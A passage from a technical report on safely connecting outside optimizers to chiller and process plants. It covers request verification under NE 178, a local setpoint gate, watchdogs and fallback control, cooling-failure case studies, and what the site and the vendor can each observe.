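Where the checks run matters more. Zhao and colleagues criticize a 2023 design by Grüner and Trosten that put verification on the Azure cloud, because this exposes the checks to attack and makes them depend on outside companies. Zhao and colleagues are promoting a rival design, which runs every step on a single computer at the plant, but their objection is sound. If an intruder in the cloud can send a bad setpoint and switch off the check that would have caught it, the check adds little protection.

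### A request to close a valve

Pakala and Diedrich demonstrate the procedure on a single water tank. A pump fills the tank through an inlet valve, and an outlet valve drains it. A local controller keeps the level between a minimum and a maximum. It closes the inlet and opens the outlet when the level comes within one unit of the maximum, and does the reverse when the level comes within one unit of the minimum.

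An outside application now sends a request to shut off the water supply. The message contains an identifier, a written description, the time, a priority (high) and an expected impact (medium). The VoR server checks that this sender may make this type of request. The only two types are opening and closing the inlet valve. The server then turns the description into a change to one named valve, and the VAS server finds the variable that controls it. The request passes acceptance because the job needs no staff on hand.

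Finally, the VAS server reads the water level. It rejects the request if the level is below the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum, because the tank should hold a reserve in case the supply never comes back. For example, if the minimum were 20 liters and the maximum 100, the midpoint would be 60, so the same command from the same sender to close the inlet would pass at 75 liters and fail at 45.

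If the request passes, the software closes both the inlet and outlet valves. Closing the outlet also keeps the local controller from undoing the request. If only the inlet were shut while the tank was draining, the level would fall until the controller opened the inlet again. An outside command and a local controller can conflict in this way even when both work as designed.

The demonstration is a prototype that assumes a valve moves whenever its variable changes. The message "implemented" therefore confirms only that the software wrote the variable, and it would appear even if the valve had stuck. Zhao and colleagues also complain that Pakala and Diedrich say too little about how the VAS server works and don't justify giving the VoR server a description of the plant's entire structure.

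Zhao and colleagues' own system adds two checks that matter for optimizers. It looks for malformed or empty requests, and it compares each requested value with the allowed operating range. They tested it on a modular plant in a laboratory, which is more like real production than a single tank is, but still quite different from a working refinery.

Industry has moved slowly. *MTP and NOA*, written by industry bodies in November 2021, said that NE 178 would follow soon, and NAMUR dates the current edition to March 10, 2025. Common technical specifications are taking even longer. ifak's *NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) Workshop in Mannheim* reports that a joint working group first met in December 2025 to plan specification work and tests for 2026. In *Call for Experts NOA Verification of Request* (2025), PI, the organization behind the PROFIBUS industrial network, invited specialists to sign up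 by mid-January. Zhao and colleagues write that most practical work so far has been proprietary, from suppliers such as ABB and Emerson.

A site that wants these protections now will probably buy one supplier's version or write its own. For a single setpoint, the logic is short enough to write out in full.

### A local gate for the example plant

Let *u* be the requested setpoint and *u*₀ the last setpoint that the plant actually carried out. Let *x* stand for the state of the plant, such as its cooling load and which chillers are in service. The gate accepts *u* only if all of the following are true:

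- The site has authorized the sender.
- Remote mode is on. (This is a switch that site staff use to allow outside setpoints.)
- The message is younger than its age limit.
- *L*(*x*) ≤ *u* ≤ *U*(*x*), where *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest setpoints that the site allows in state *x*.
- |*u* − *u*₀| ≤ *r*, where *r* is the largest step that the site allows in one cycle.

In the example plant, the age limit is 10 minutes, the range is 6 to 12 °C and the largest step is 0.5 °C per five-minute cycle. At first, the site uses the same range in every state.

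When a request fails a condition, the gate can reject it, which leaves the last executed setpoint in force, or clip it, which replaces the requested value with the nearest one the gate would accept. This gate clips a request if its only fault is too large a step, and otherwise rejects it. Each row below starts from 9.0 °C, with an authorized sender and remote mode on.

| Request | Age | Result | New setpoint | Reason |
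|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 °C | 1 minute | Accepted | 9.5 °C | The step is exactly 0.5 °C |
| 12.5 °C | 1 minute | Rejected | 9.0 °C | Above the 12 °C limit |
| 11.0 °C | 1 minute | Clipped | 9.5 °C | Within range, but a step of 2.0 °C |
| 9.4 °C | 14 minutes | Rejected | 9.0 °C | Too old |

A request for 11.0 °C moves the plant, while a request for 12.5 °C leaves it where it was. The 11.0 °C setpoint is plausible, but the change is too fast. A request for 12.5 °C means that the optimizer is working with the wrong limits or has some other fault, so even the direction of the request, toward warmer water, should carry no weight. An engineer should investigate the fault.

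The gate must check the range before it clips a request. If it clipped first, the request for 12.5 °C would become 9.5 °C, pass the range check and take effect, and nobody would learn that the optimizer had requested an out-of-range value. The gate must also measure each step from the last executed setpoint. If it measured from the last request, a sender could request 11.0 °C twice, and the gate would let the second request through in full because it showed no change from the first.

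Clipping is much weaker than rejection when the optimizer repeats the same request. If it sends 11.0 °C in every cycle, the gate raises the setpoint to 9.5, 10.0, 10.5 and then 11.0 °C, reaching the requested value in four cycles. The vendor also needs to know which setpoint the plant actually used. Otherwise, its model may attribute to 11.0 °C a result that 9.5 °C produced.

Clipping can cause further trouble when an optimizer chooses several values together, as in the trials with Trane, where it chose 12. If a gate clipped one and passed the other 11, the plant would run on a combination that the optimizer had never evaluated. Rejecting the whole set would be safer, much as a request is rejected under NE 178 when one of its changes is impossible.

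The old request for 9.4 °C would have been unremarkable if it had arrived promptly, but the optimizer chose it for conditions that are now almost three cycles out of date, and a large computing job may have started since. Ideally, the site should measure a request's age from when the sensors took the readings, because a message sent a minute ago can be based on much older data. The vendor's and site's clocks also have to agree. If the vendor's clock ran five minutes fast, the 14-minute-old message would look nine minutes old and pass the age check. The site also needs a watchdog, a timer that hands control to its conventional rules if no acceptable request arrives for too long.

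### Six small steps

Suppose the optimizer requests 9.5 °C, then 10.0 °C in the next cycle, and so on up to 12.0 °C. Every message is fresh and comes from an authorized sender, every value is within range, and every step is exactly 0.5 °C. The gate accepts all six requests, and the setpoint rises by 3 °C in half an hour.

A setpoint of 12.0 °C may be safe and save electricity on a mild afternoon when few servers are busy, but it may be too warm for the hall at high load.

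The step limit helps here by giving the control room half an hour to notice the trend, but it controls only how fast the setpoint moves. The upper limit has to control where the setpoint ends up, and a fixed one has to suit every condition the plant will meet. If the site sets it at 12.0 °C, the gate will allow that temperature even on the busiest day of the year. Setting it at 10.0 °C to be safe on that day gives up savings on all the others.

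A better limit would depend on the state of the plant, which is why the formula uses *U*(*x*) rather than a number. The site might allow 12.0 °C when the load is below half of the capacity in service and 10.0 °C when it is above. On a busy day, the same series of requests would then stop at 10.0 °C after two steps. The rule would also cover the chiller that is out of service for cleaning, as long as the site's own systems show that it is out.

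A gate that checks only new requests would still miss some cases, such as a jump in load when the setpoint is already at 12.0 °C, a value that was permissible when the gate accepted it. So the gate has to apply the limit to the current setpoint as well, and lower that setpoint when conditions change. The step limit would then slow the correction, because going back from 12.0 to 9.0 °C at 0.5 °C per cycle takes another half hour. A site might therefore choose a small limit for steps toward warmer water and a larger one for steps toward colder water, as far as the chillers can tolerate it.

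A limit that accounts for load, weather and the condition of every machine is itself a model of the plant, and somebody at the site has to keep it accurate. A simple rule that the control room understands may be more useful than an elaborate one that nobody has checked since commissioning, but it should include at least the few conditions that make an ordinary setpoint dangerous.

### The Equinix outage in Singapore

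On October 14, 2023, the cooling system failed at an Equinix data center in Singapore, and two banks, DBS and Citibank, lost services. The published accounts don't mention AI or an optimizer, but the case is relevant because Equinix attributed the failure to a wrong command from a contractor working on the site's systems.

Mondo Visione's *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023) gives the government's explanation. The temperature in the data center rose above its normal range, and the banks' computer systems shut down. Both banks turned to back-up data centers but could not fully recover, because of a network misconfiguration at DBS and connectivity problems at Citibank. Both had tested their back-ups every year without finding these faults. Services began to return that evening and were fully restored early the next morning. By then, up to 810,000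 attempts to reach the banks' digital services had failed, and customers had been unable to complete about 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions.

Data Center Dynamics' *Equinix blames Singapore outage on third party contractor* cites the *Business Times* for Equinix's account that, during a planned system upgrade, a contractor mistakenly sent a command that shut valves on the buffer tanks, which store cold water for the cooling system. In an emailed statement quoted in ZDNET's *Equinix's data center system upgrade results in hours-long disruption at banks*, Equinix also placed the fault in the chilled water system during the upgrade.

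The government's reply confirms the cooling failure and the damage but doesn't mention a contractor. The claim that a contractor was involved rests on Equinix's word, and Equinix had an obvious interest in blaming someone else. *Disruptions to critical services highlight urgent need to dig deep*, a commentary from NTU, a Singapore university, repeats the explanation but also attributes it to Equinix, so it adds no independent support. The explanation is still plausible.

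If it is right, several of the gate's checks would not have stopped the signal. The contractor was presumably there with permission, so the signal would have passed a check on the sender. It was presumably also fresh, and it would have passed a simple range check because "closed" is a normal position for a valve. A check like the one on the water tank would have had a much better chance, because it could have blocked the signal while the halls still needed the water behind the valves. It isn't clear from the accounts whether Equinix had such a check.

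They don't show how the signal reached the valves either. This matters for a site with an outside optimizer because a gate on the optimizer's connection doesn't stop a command that arrives through a contractor's maintenance tool. The site's most important limits therefore belong in the local control system, close enough to the equipment that every remote command has to pass through them.

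## When the connection or the vendor's service fails

A local gate that rejects bad setpoints can't supply replacements. If the vendor's setpoints stop coming, the site has to notice and run the plant some other way before anything overheats.

### Five ways to lose the optimizer

The simplest failure is a dropped connection. A router breaks or the internet provider has a fault, and the gateway gets no answer. A site can catch this quickly with a heartbeat, a short message that the vendor's service sends at fixed intervals to show it is still running. In the example plant, the service might send one every 30 seconds, and the gateway might treat the connection as lost after three missing heartbeats, or 1.5 minutes. Without a heartbeat, the site would notice the failure only when a setpoint didn't arrive, and setpoints come only every five minutes.

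A connection can also fail in only one direction. The site's readings stop reaching the vendor, while the vendor's setpoints keep arriving, calculated from the last readings that got through. The site can detect this if each setpoint includes the time of the readings used to calculate it.

The optimizer can also stop computing while the link still works. It may have crashed while another program on the same computer keeps sending heartbeats and perhaps resends the last setpoint. A heartbeat alone shows only that some program is running. A better heartbeat includes a counter that increases each time the optimizer finishes a calculation. If the counter doesn't increase for longer than a cycle should take, the optimizer has stopped.

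Old commands can arrive after an outage. Suppose the link fails for 40 minutes while a message broker stores the vendor's requests. When the link returns, eight requests are waiting, and a gateway that carried them out in order would take the plant through eight setpoints chosen for earlier conditions. The gate's age check removes most of them, but one or two may still be recent enough to pass, so the gateway should keep only the newest. Stale requests have also caused problems in other kinds of automation. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reports that while Microsoft was recovering from a cooling failure in Sydney in 2023, one of its automated tools approved stale requests and marked healthy machines as unhealthy, which slowed the recovery of its storage systems.

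Finally, the service can end permanently because the vendor goes bankrupt or drops the product. At the plant, the first hour looks exactly like a dropped connection, and staff can't use a timer to distinguish the two. They find out from a letter or, at worst, by calling the vendor and getting no answer.

### Hold, move to a safe value, or fall back

Once the watchdog runs out, something has to replace the missing setpoint. Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* describes how one of the company's standard control loops can hold the last setpoint, switch to a preset value, or take the last measurement as its new target.

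Holding the last setpoint avoids any sudden change, so it works well for a gap of a few minutes. It works less well over longer gaps because the load changes while the setpoint stays fixed. If the optimizer's last setpoint was 12.0 °C on a quiet afternoon, the example plant would still be supplying 12.0 °C water when a large computing job started that evening. Using the last measurement as the setpoint adds the risk of locking in an error. If the water had drifted up to 11 °C against a target of 9.5 °C, the loop's new target would be 11 °C.

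A preset value, say 7 °C, can suit the busiest day the plant has to handle. It wastes electricity on other days, but that's acceptable for a few hours. However, a temperature setpoint can't start another chiller, so 7 °C is safe only if enough chillers are already running. In a refinery, the right value for one variable may depend on several others, so a single safe number may not exist.

Fallback control can respond to the load and start more machines, so it is the best choice for a long outage. It is also the most complicated of the three and may have gone unused the longest. The example plant could sensibly hold the last setpoint for one missed message, then switch to fallback control, and use the preset value if the fallback rules also fail.

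### Remote cascade and its timeout

Control engineers dealt with this problem long before cloud optimizers existed. Foundation Fieldbus, a standard for networks of plant instruments and controllers, divides control into function blocks. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)* describes a mode called remote cascade, in which a block takes its setpoint from an outside application. If the application doesn't update the setpoint within a set time, the block leaves remote cascade, which engineers call shedding. The site chooses in advance where it goes:

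- **Normal shed:** the next mode in a fixed order of priority that the site permits.
- **Shed to Auto:** the block keeps controlling, but with a local setpoint.
- **Shed to Manual:** a person sets the block's output directly.
- **Shed to Retained:** the next mode in the order that the site has already selected as a target.

Auto is probably the right fallback for a chiller, because Manual would leave the output where it was until somebody got to a screen and changed it. But Auto works well only if the local setpoint is suitable, and that setpoint might be the optimizer's last value or a number an operator typed in months ago. The site needs to check which.

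Two other settings are worth checking before a site connects an outside optimizer. The first is the setpoint limits, which a block applies to remote values only if an engineer switches on an option. The second is remote output mode, in which the outside application sets the block's output directly. In an output block, this mode bypasses the limits on the setpoint and its rate of change, so a vendor would need a very good reason to ask for it.

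Timeouts may also differ in what resets them. According to NI, the block sheds if the application hasn't *updated* the setpoint in time. A user on a forum for Emerson's DeltaV control system writes in *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)* that DeltaV sheds if the value hasn't *changed*. One forum reply is weak evidence of how DeltaV works, but the difference is worth testing on any system. A timer that requires a change would trip when a working optimizer correctly sends 9.5 °C all night, while one that accepts any update would not trip if a stuck program kept rewriting that value.

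Engineers can also defeat the timeout by making it too long. A manufacturer's troubleshooting table, reproduced by ManualsOnline, lists a timer set too low as one cause of blocks dropping out of remote cascade unexpectedly. The listed remedy is to increase the timer. That stops the unwanted dropouts, but the plant then takes longer to react to a real failure.

### A gradual transfer

A sudden switch can also cause trouble. If the setpoint dropped from 12.0 to 8.0 °C in one step, every chiller would increase its output at once. To avoid this, the incoming controller usually starts from the current value and moves toward its own target at a limited rate. Fieldbus blocks support this by sending their current value back to the controller that is about to take over.

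At the gate's ordinary limit of 0.5 °C per five minutes, going from 12.0 to 8.0 °C would take 40 minutes. A site could reasonably allow a faster rate, such as 1 °C per minute, when switching to fallback control, and keep the slower rate for returning control to the optimizer.

Switching machines on may take longer than changing a temperature. In Luo and colleagues' trials, a chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours. If an optimizer failed just after switching a chiller off, fallback control might have to wait most of that time to switch it back on, unless the site had allowed an exception for emergencies.

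### How long the plant can wait

All of this has to finish before the plant reaches its limit:

detection time + transfer time + recovery time < time to the limit

Detection time runs from the last good setpoint until the site declares the optimizer lost. Transfer time is how long the handover takes, and recovery time is how long the plant then needs to stop the warming.

Suppose the air in the hall is at 24 °C and must not exceed 32 °C. A large job starts just after the last good setpoint, and the hall warms by 0.5 °C a minute. It reaches the limit in (32 − 24) / 0.5 = 16 minutes. The transfer takes 1 minute and the recovery takes 8. The table assumes that the hall keeps warming at the same rate until the recovery is complete.

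| What triggers the fallback | Detection | Total | Hall temperature by then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No setpoint for 10 minutes | 10 min | 19 min | 33.5 °C | Fails |
| Heartbeat lost for 1.5 minutes | 1.5 min | 10.5 min | 29.25 °C | Passes |
| Optimizer frozen, heartbeat still arriving, 10-minute setpoint timeout | 10 min | 19 min | 33.5 °C | Fails |
| Hall air reaches 26 °C | 4 min | 13 min | 30.5 °C | Passes |

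A fast heartbeat detects a dropped connection, but it doesn't prove that the setpoints are fresh. If the optimizer freezes while the heartbeat continues, the site relies on its 10-minute setpoint timeout. To pass in every case, that timeout must be shorter than 16 − 1 − 8 = 7 minutes. Because setpoints arrive every five minutes, a single lost message would then send the plant to fallback control. If the vendor sent a setpoint every two minutes, the site could tolerate two lost messages in a row and still keep the timeout under seven minutes.

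The 26 °C trigger works whatever has gone wrong with the optimizer, as long as the temperature sensor is accurate. It is consistent with advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC that sites set thresholds for returning to non-AI control when an AI system performs badly.

The 0.5 °C a minute is an invented figure, and real halls can warm much faster if they lose all their cooling. Data Center Knowledge's *How Much Time, Once the Cooling Fails?* describes an older case in which an electrical short disabled the chillers at a full Hosting365 data center. The temperature rose by about 2 °C a minute, and parts of the data center passed 40 °C within 15 minutes. Staff found the fault within 10 minutes and had the chillers running within 20, but servers had already begun to shut down.

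At that rate, the example hall would have only four minutes, so even instant detection would be too late, because recovery alone takes eight. Eight minutes is realistic for a plant that has to restart its chillers. Engineered Systems' *The heat is on but the CRACs are off* gives an example restart after a power failure in which the room's air conditioners take eight and a half minutes to get properly cold water. It adds that how fast the room warms depends mostly on the density of the server load.

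Losing the optimizer is usually milder, because the chillers keep running at the last setpoint. The worst case is when the optimizer and the cooling fail together, perhaps because the same power cut stopped both. A site can prepare for that by storing cold water or keeping a spare chiller running, but a better watchdog won't help.

Liquid-cooled chips may overheat much sooner than an air-cooled hall when cooling fails, but how soon is less well known. ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, has invited research to measure what happens when chips producing up to 1,000 watts of heat lose some or all of their coolant flow. A site that uses one of the fast cooling agents should measure how quickly it warms before choosing a timeout.

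### Too hot to restart

Microsoft's cooling failure in Sydney shows how staff can run out of time to restore cooling, though no account of it mentions an optimizer. On August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from one of the company's data center sites, and the voltage dipped. According to Microsoft's final review, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*, chillers for several data centers shut down, and 13 of them didn't restart automatically. Staff went up to the roofs and restarted them one after another.

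By the time they reached the last five chillers, the water in the loop was too warm to restart them, because a protective mechanism blocks restarts at high water temperatures to prevent damage. The two halls they served needed at least four of the seven installed chillers working. The five in use had stopped, and iTnews reports that only one of the two on standby worked.

According to Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023), the voltage dipped at 08:41 UTC, and monitoring of the storage and database services raised its first alarms at 10:30, almost two hours later. At 11:34, Microsoft decided to shut down the equipment in both halls. With less heat coming from the servers, the water cooled enough for the chillers to restart at 12:12, and the halls had returned to normal temperatures by 13:30. Most services recovered that night, but the last took until September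 3.

The time to the limit must therefore be measured to whichever limit comes first, which may be the point at which the recovery procedure stops working. In Sydney, that point was a water temperature. This time may also differ between chillers. The engineering consultancy Cundall simulated a loss of power and compared the results with a live test in October 2025. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* reports that the chillers closest to the servers received warm water sooner than those in the middle of the network.

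Microsoft first blamed a shortage of staff. It had three people on site at night who could reset the chillers, and it temporarily raised the number to seven. In its final review, Microsoft said three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers serving the heaviest loads. Resetting chillers in that order costs little and would help at any plant where people can't reach every machine in time.

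### Cloud outages in 2025 and 2026

Cloud services fail often enough that a site should plan for an outage lasting most of a day. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that Azure's AI services in central Sweden failed intermittently for almost six hours on September 29, 2026. The next evening, several Azure networking services failed intermittently for nearly as long across more than 30 regions. An earlier power problem in Microsoft's West US region lasted more than 20 hours, from 07:58 UTC on February 7 until 04:24 the next day.

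Microsoft's reviews of the September outages don't mention effects on industrial plants. The clearest report of physical disruption concerns an outage in its West Europe region in November 2025. A power dip took all the cooling units offline, and equipment shut down to prevent heat damage. The trade publication W.Media reports delays and interruptions at Dutch transport services, including the national railway. A chiller fault at the cloud host can also stop an optimizer that is cooling another building. A data center that hosts its own cooling optimizer is in a worse position, because a cooling failure could shut down the servers that run the optimizer.

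In the Swedish outage, a routine software update cleared stored data at a busy hour, and traffic to one internal service rose to about 20 times its normal level. Automated health checks tested whether each copy of that service could reach its database. The copies couldn't open new connections, so the checks restarted them, which left fewer copies to handle the traffic. Service recovered only after engineers stopped the health check from depending on a remote connection. A plant's watchdog should likewise run on site and be able to detect the loss of the cloud service without relying on it.

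The outage on September 30 affected ExpressRoute, a private link between customers' own networks and Azure. Some gateways lost their connection because they couldn't retrieve their settings. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded the last good settings from local storage and reconnected. The example hall would have passed its limit 14 minutes before they reconnected. Microsoft told customers that they could have done nothing to avoid the incident or reduce its effects. But a site that received its setpoints over such a link could still have had good fallback control.

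### Growing rooms that kept running

IOGRUCloud is a climate control system for greenhouses and indoor farms that handles all urgent control tasks on site. *IOGRUCloud* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) reports on more than 30 commercial facilities in eight US states between 2017 and 2024. Each facility has local controllers, typically one for every five to ten growing zones, with hardware watchdogs and their own copies of the setpoints, growing schedules and learned settings. The cloud service compares facilities, trains models across them and supports the most advanced optimization, but the local controllers can maintain the right temperature and humidity without it.

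Vakhnovskyi writes that internet and cloud failures were frequent, and that facilities kept operating normally when they lost their connection for hours or days, as they should with this design. But he is the founder and chief technology officer of the company that sells the system, and he doesn't report how many outages there were, how many facilities they affected or what the temperatures did meanwhile. The paper is good evidence that the design is practical, but weaker evidence of how well it performed.

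Local control also fails. Vakhnovskyi reports that individual components failed regularly, and he attributes the system's uptime to redundancy rather than reliable parts.

### Returning to the optimizer

Giving control back to the optimizer as soon as the heartbeat returns is unwise, because the service may not have fully recovered. In the ExpressRoute outage, gateways restarted after an update, and Azure marked them as healthy before they had recovered their settings. The update then moved on to the backup gateways, which left some customers with no working gateway.

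An optimizer can come back just as unprepared. Phaidra's agents at Merck keep receiving data while they are switched off, but an outage can cut off the data too. In the meantime, a technician may have taken a chiller out of service, and an operator may have changed several setpoints by hand. The example plant could require the following before it returns control:

- The connection has been steady for 30 minutes.
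- The optimizer has received a full set of current readings, including which machines are in service.
- Its last few setpoints, recorded in shadow mode but not carried out, would all have passed the gate.
- Its next setpoint starts from the one in force, so the plant doesn't jump.

The waiting period also stops an unreliable connection from switching the plant back and forth all afternoon.

Whether a person should also approve the return is less clear. Each of the Fieldbus options has a "No Return" version, which keeps the block out of remote cascade after the fault has cleared, and Rockwell Automation's controllers can hold their fallback state until someone resets it. Approval makes sense after a long outage or a bad setpoint. If it were required after every two-minute interruption, people would soon approve without checking, so an automatic return is better after short interruptions.

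If the vendor serves hundreds of plants, they may all try to reconnect at the same moment after an outage, and the surge could bring its service down again. The vendor can avoid this by having them reconnect in groups.

### When the service ends for good

Fallback control can carry a plant through a night. If the vendor is never coming back, the plant may have to run that way for months, through weather that the fallback rules haven't faced since the optimizer arrived. CISA and ASD's ACSC want incident plans to cover how a site would bypass or replace an AI system. To do either, the site needs to hold certain things before the service ends, and the contract has to entitle it to them:

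- Fallback rules that match the plant as it is now, with its current equipment.
- Its own record of past readings and setpoints, in a format that another company can use.
- The list that links the vendor's names for setpoints to variables in the BMS.
- The limits on each setpoint, with the reasons for them.

The reasons for setpoints are easy to lose. For instance, someone who inherited the setpoints from Luo and colleagues' trials might copy the 2 °F correction for one chiller's faulty sensor to a chiller whose sensor is accurate.

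To keep using the same optimizer, the site would need a copy of the trained model, the software that runs it and a license that doesn't depend on contacting the vendor's server. The model would become less accurate as the plant changed, so a copy that nobody can retrain would be useful only temporarily. Without retraining, an on-premises optimizer such as Imubit's would soon have the same problem.

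### Keeping the skill to run the plant

Staff also need to know how to run the plant without the optimizer. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Both agencies recommend maintaining those skills, including the ability to check an AI system's output against other sensors or the operator's own senses.

Operators get less practice as automation improves. Vakhnovskyi reports that at one Illinois growing facility, operators' monthly hours fell from 480 to 80, and they moved from constant monitoring to handling exceptions. This saves labor but leaves them much less practice at noticing what normal operation looks like. Merck's plants were on local control for nearly four hours on an average day in 2022, which reduced the savings but gave the operators regular practice.

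After the Sydney failure, Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data center operations in the Asia-Pacific region, argued that software rather than people should have restarted the chillers. Microsoft has since updated its chiller management system to do so. He is right about failures that leave only minutes to respond, since nobody can count on reaching a roof in time. But the automatic restart was supposed to work in Sydney too, and when it didn't, the outcome depended on a few people and a written procedure. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, told Data Center Dynamics that a well-designed drill might have helped the team or revealed that it needed more staff.

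The obvious drill for a site with an outside optimizer is to disconnect the optimizer on purpose and measure, rather than guess, how long detection, transfer and recovery take. This also tests the watchdog and the fallback rules together. Some drills should be held on hot, busy days with extra staff present, because fallback rules that work on a quiet night may not work at full load.

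## What the site and the vendor can see

A drill shows how the plant runs without the optimizer. The rest of the time, the site's staff have to judge the optimizer while it is working, and the vendor has to judge the plant remotely. The connection between them usually carries only some of the information each side needs.

### What the control room needs from the optimizer

Suppose an operator at the example plant comes on shift and sees a supply setpoint of 11.0 °C. The optimizer may have chosen it for a quiet afternoon, or a technician may have typed it in that morning. If the watchdog has just tripped, the setpoint could also be left over from an optimizer that is no longer running. The operator should respond differently in each case but can't tell from the number alone which one applies.

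The table lists what the optimizer's software could report alongside the setpoint. An active constraint is a limit that currently prevents the optimizer from making a cheaper choice.

| Information | Example | Who needs it first |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Closed loop, manual or fallback control | Operator, at once |
| Requested and executed setpoints | Requested 11.0 °C, executed 9.5 °C | Operator, at once |
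| Active constraint | Hall air must stay below 26 °C | Operator, within minutes |
| Predicted effect | Hall air at 25.2 °C in 15 minutes | Operator, within minutes |
| Confidence | Standard deviation of 0.3 °C | Engineer, at the next review |
| Objective | Lowest energy use for the chiller plant | Engineer, at the next review |
| Model version | Installed at midnight | Engineer, at the next review |

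An investigator may need all seven months later, with the time of each and the readings behind it.

The predicted effect is probably the most useful item for an operator, who can check it without understanding neural networks. If the optimizer predicted hall air at 25.2 °C and the sensor reads 26.4 °C 15 minutes later, either the prediction or the sensor is wrong, or something has changed in the hall. One miss may only mean that a large computing job has started, but several misses in the same direction are a good reason to call the vendor.

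The optimizer's confidence is harder for operators to use. They can't do much with a standard deviation like the one in the trials with Trane, which also doesn't reflect errors that all ten networks share. A plain warning that the optimizer is outside familiar conditions would help more. So would a flag on exploratory setpoints, because an operator who doesn't know that a setpoint is a deliberate experiment may spend hours looking for a fault.

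Engineers can use active constraints to find limits that are too tight. Luo and colleagues regularly compared the optimizer's choices with those of Trane's rules, and several times found that the rules had taken an action the optimizer's limits prohibited. They then worked with Trane to relax those limits. A record of which constraints were active, and for how long, might have helped them find the tight limits sooner.

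Some vendors already offer part of this. Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production* describes control room screens that show the controller's status, its planned moves and the predicted path of the process. Operators adjust the controller's limits on these screens, within a range that engineers set. This is the vendor's own description, and it doesn't mention model versions or confidence.

CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest putting such displays into the screens that operators already use. They warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, so a site shouldn't send all seven items to the alarm list. The agencies also say the vendor should tell its customers if it discovers signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A vendor with hundreds of sites may see a fault at one plant long before it appears at the others.

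### What sensor readings leave out

Sensor values are easy to send to the vendor because the BMS already stores them under fixed names. Much of what the site's staff know isn't in the BMS. The order to clean a chiller is in the maintenance system, and a temporary limit may be in an email or on a whiteboard. A technician who switches a pump to manual may tell only the next shift, and a bypass valve opened by hand may have no sensor.

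Equipment status doesn't supply the missing information, because a chiller that isn't needed and one that has been taken apart can both appear as "off".

Limits cause similar trouble. Luo and colleagues give the formula for a temperature limit that depended on six other quantities, some of them measured and others set by the facility manager, who might change them. If the manager changes one of those values and the vendor's copy isn't updated, the optimizer will keep using the old limit.

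A correct algorithm can do real damage this way. Suppose a technician at the example plant disconnects the hall's air sensor for repair and sets the BMS to show a fixed 24.0 °C, so that alarms don't sound in the meantime. The air handlers' water valves are already fully open, so each degree of warmer water makes the hall about one degree warmer. Events might then run as follows:

1. The optimizer raises the supply setpoint from 9.0 to 9.5 °C and predicts slightly warmer air.
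2. The next reading is still 24.0 °C, which leaves apparent room for another step.
3. The optimizer raises the setpoint to 10.0 °C, and the reading doesn't move.
4. After six cycles the setpoint is 12.0 °C, the reading is 24.0 °C and the hall is approaching 27 °C.

Every message was on time and every step was within the gate's limits. The gate's upper limit won't help either if it depends on hall temperature and uses the same sensor. The vendor may retrain the model that night on half an hour of data in which warmer water apparently had no effect on the hall.

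The teams in the trials with Trane found stuck sensors, missing data, impossible values and sudden jumps. Some readings were in different units from the limits set for them. Software caught many of these problems during operation and filled short gaps with earlier readings. People found others only by watching closely, or by noticing that the plant had stopped using the optimizer. Luo and colleagues turned the first site's problems into a checklist, which made the second site much quicker to prepare. But even with a checklist, a vendor can't tell from the data why a reading has stopped changing, because a broken sensor looks the same as a placeholder value entered by a technician.

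The site could send a short status list with each batch of readings, showing which machines are available, out of service or in manual, which readings are placeholders, and which temporary limits apply and until when. Staff should update the list as part of a job they already do, such as issuing a work permit, because they will soon forget a separate form for the vendor. If a machine's status is missing, the optimizer should treat the machine as unavailable. This will waste some energy, but assuming the machine is available could leave the hall short of cooling.

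### When the plant carries out something else

A vendor with complete and accurate data on the equipment can still misread how the plant responds to a setpoint. In the trials with Trane, the BMS ran safety checks on each action and could modify it before passing it to the equipment. If the BMS changes a setpoint and the vendor records the original one, the model learns to link the plant's response to a setpoint that was never applied. Luo and colleagues don't say which version went into their training data, so there is no evidence that their model had this problem, but any system that can modify the vendor's requests needs to rule it out.

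Suppose the example plant has a setpoint of 9.0 °C and draws 500 kW, the hall is at 24 °C, and the air handlers' valves are again fully open. The optimizer requests 11.0 °C, and the gate clips the request to 9.5 °C. Power falls by 8 kW, and the hall warms by 0.5 °C. The vendor's model will learn very different effects of setpoint on power and hall temperature depending on whether the vendor records the requested 11.0 °C or the applied 9.5 °C.

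| | If the vendor records 11.0 °C | If the vendor records 9.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent change in setpoint | 2.0 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Apparent power saving per degree | 4 kW | 16 kW |
| Apparent warming of the hall per degree | 0.25 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Predicted hall temperature at a setpoint of 12.0 °C | 24.75 °C | 27 °C |

The false record understates both the savings from warmer water and the resulting rise in hall air temperature. The first error costs money, but the second is worse because it can put the hall over its temperature limit. If that limit is 26 °C, the model in the first column would accept a setpoint of 12.0 °C, and the hall air would exceed the limit by a full degree.

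Clipping affects the largest requests, so most of the model's evidence about large moves could be wrong in the same direction. That would matter much more than one bad record among thousands. An ensemble like the one in the trials with Trane wouldn't reveal the problem, because all ten networks would train on the same false records and could make similar predictions.

The remedy is to record the request, the gate's decision, the setpoint held in the BMS and the measured water temperature as separate entries. The setpoint and the measured temperature can also differ, because a chiller at full capacity may never reach its setpoint.

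### A field test in an Indiana house

The best field evidence on mismatched actions comes from a test of two controllers on the heat pump of an occupied 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025, *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*). Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan many steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The reinforcement learning controller planned similarly but also updated its model and priorities every night from the latest data. Both controllers chose a thermostat setpoint every hour and looked 24 hours ahead.

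Each controller ran for about a month, MPC in early 2023 and reinforcement learning in early 2025. After dropping incomplete days, the team had 23 days of data for each and 65 days of ordinary thermostat operation for comparison.

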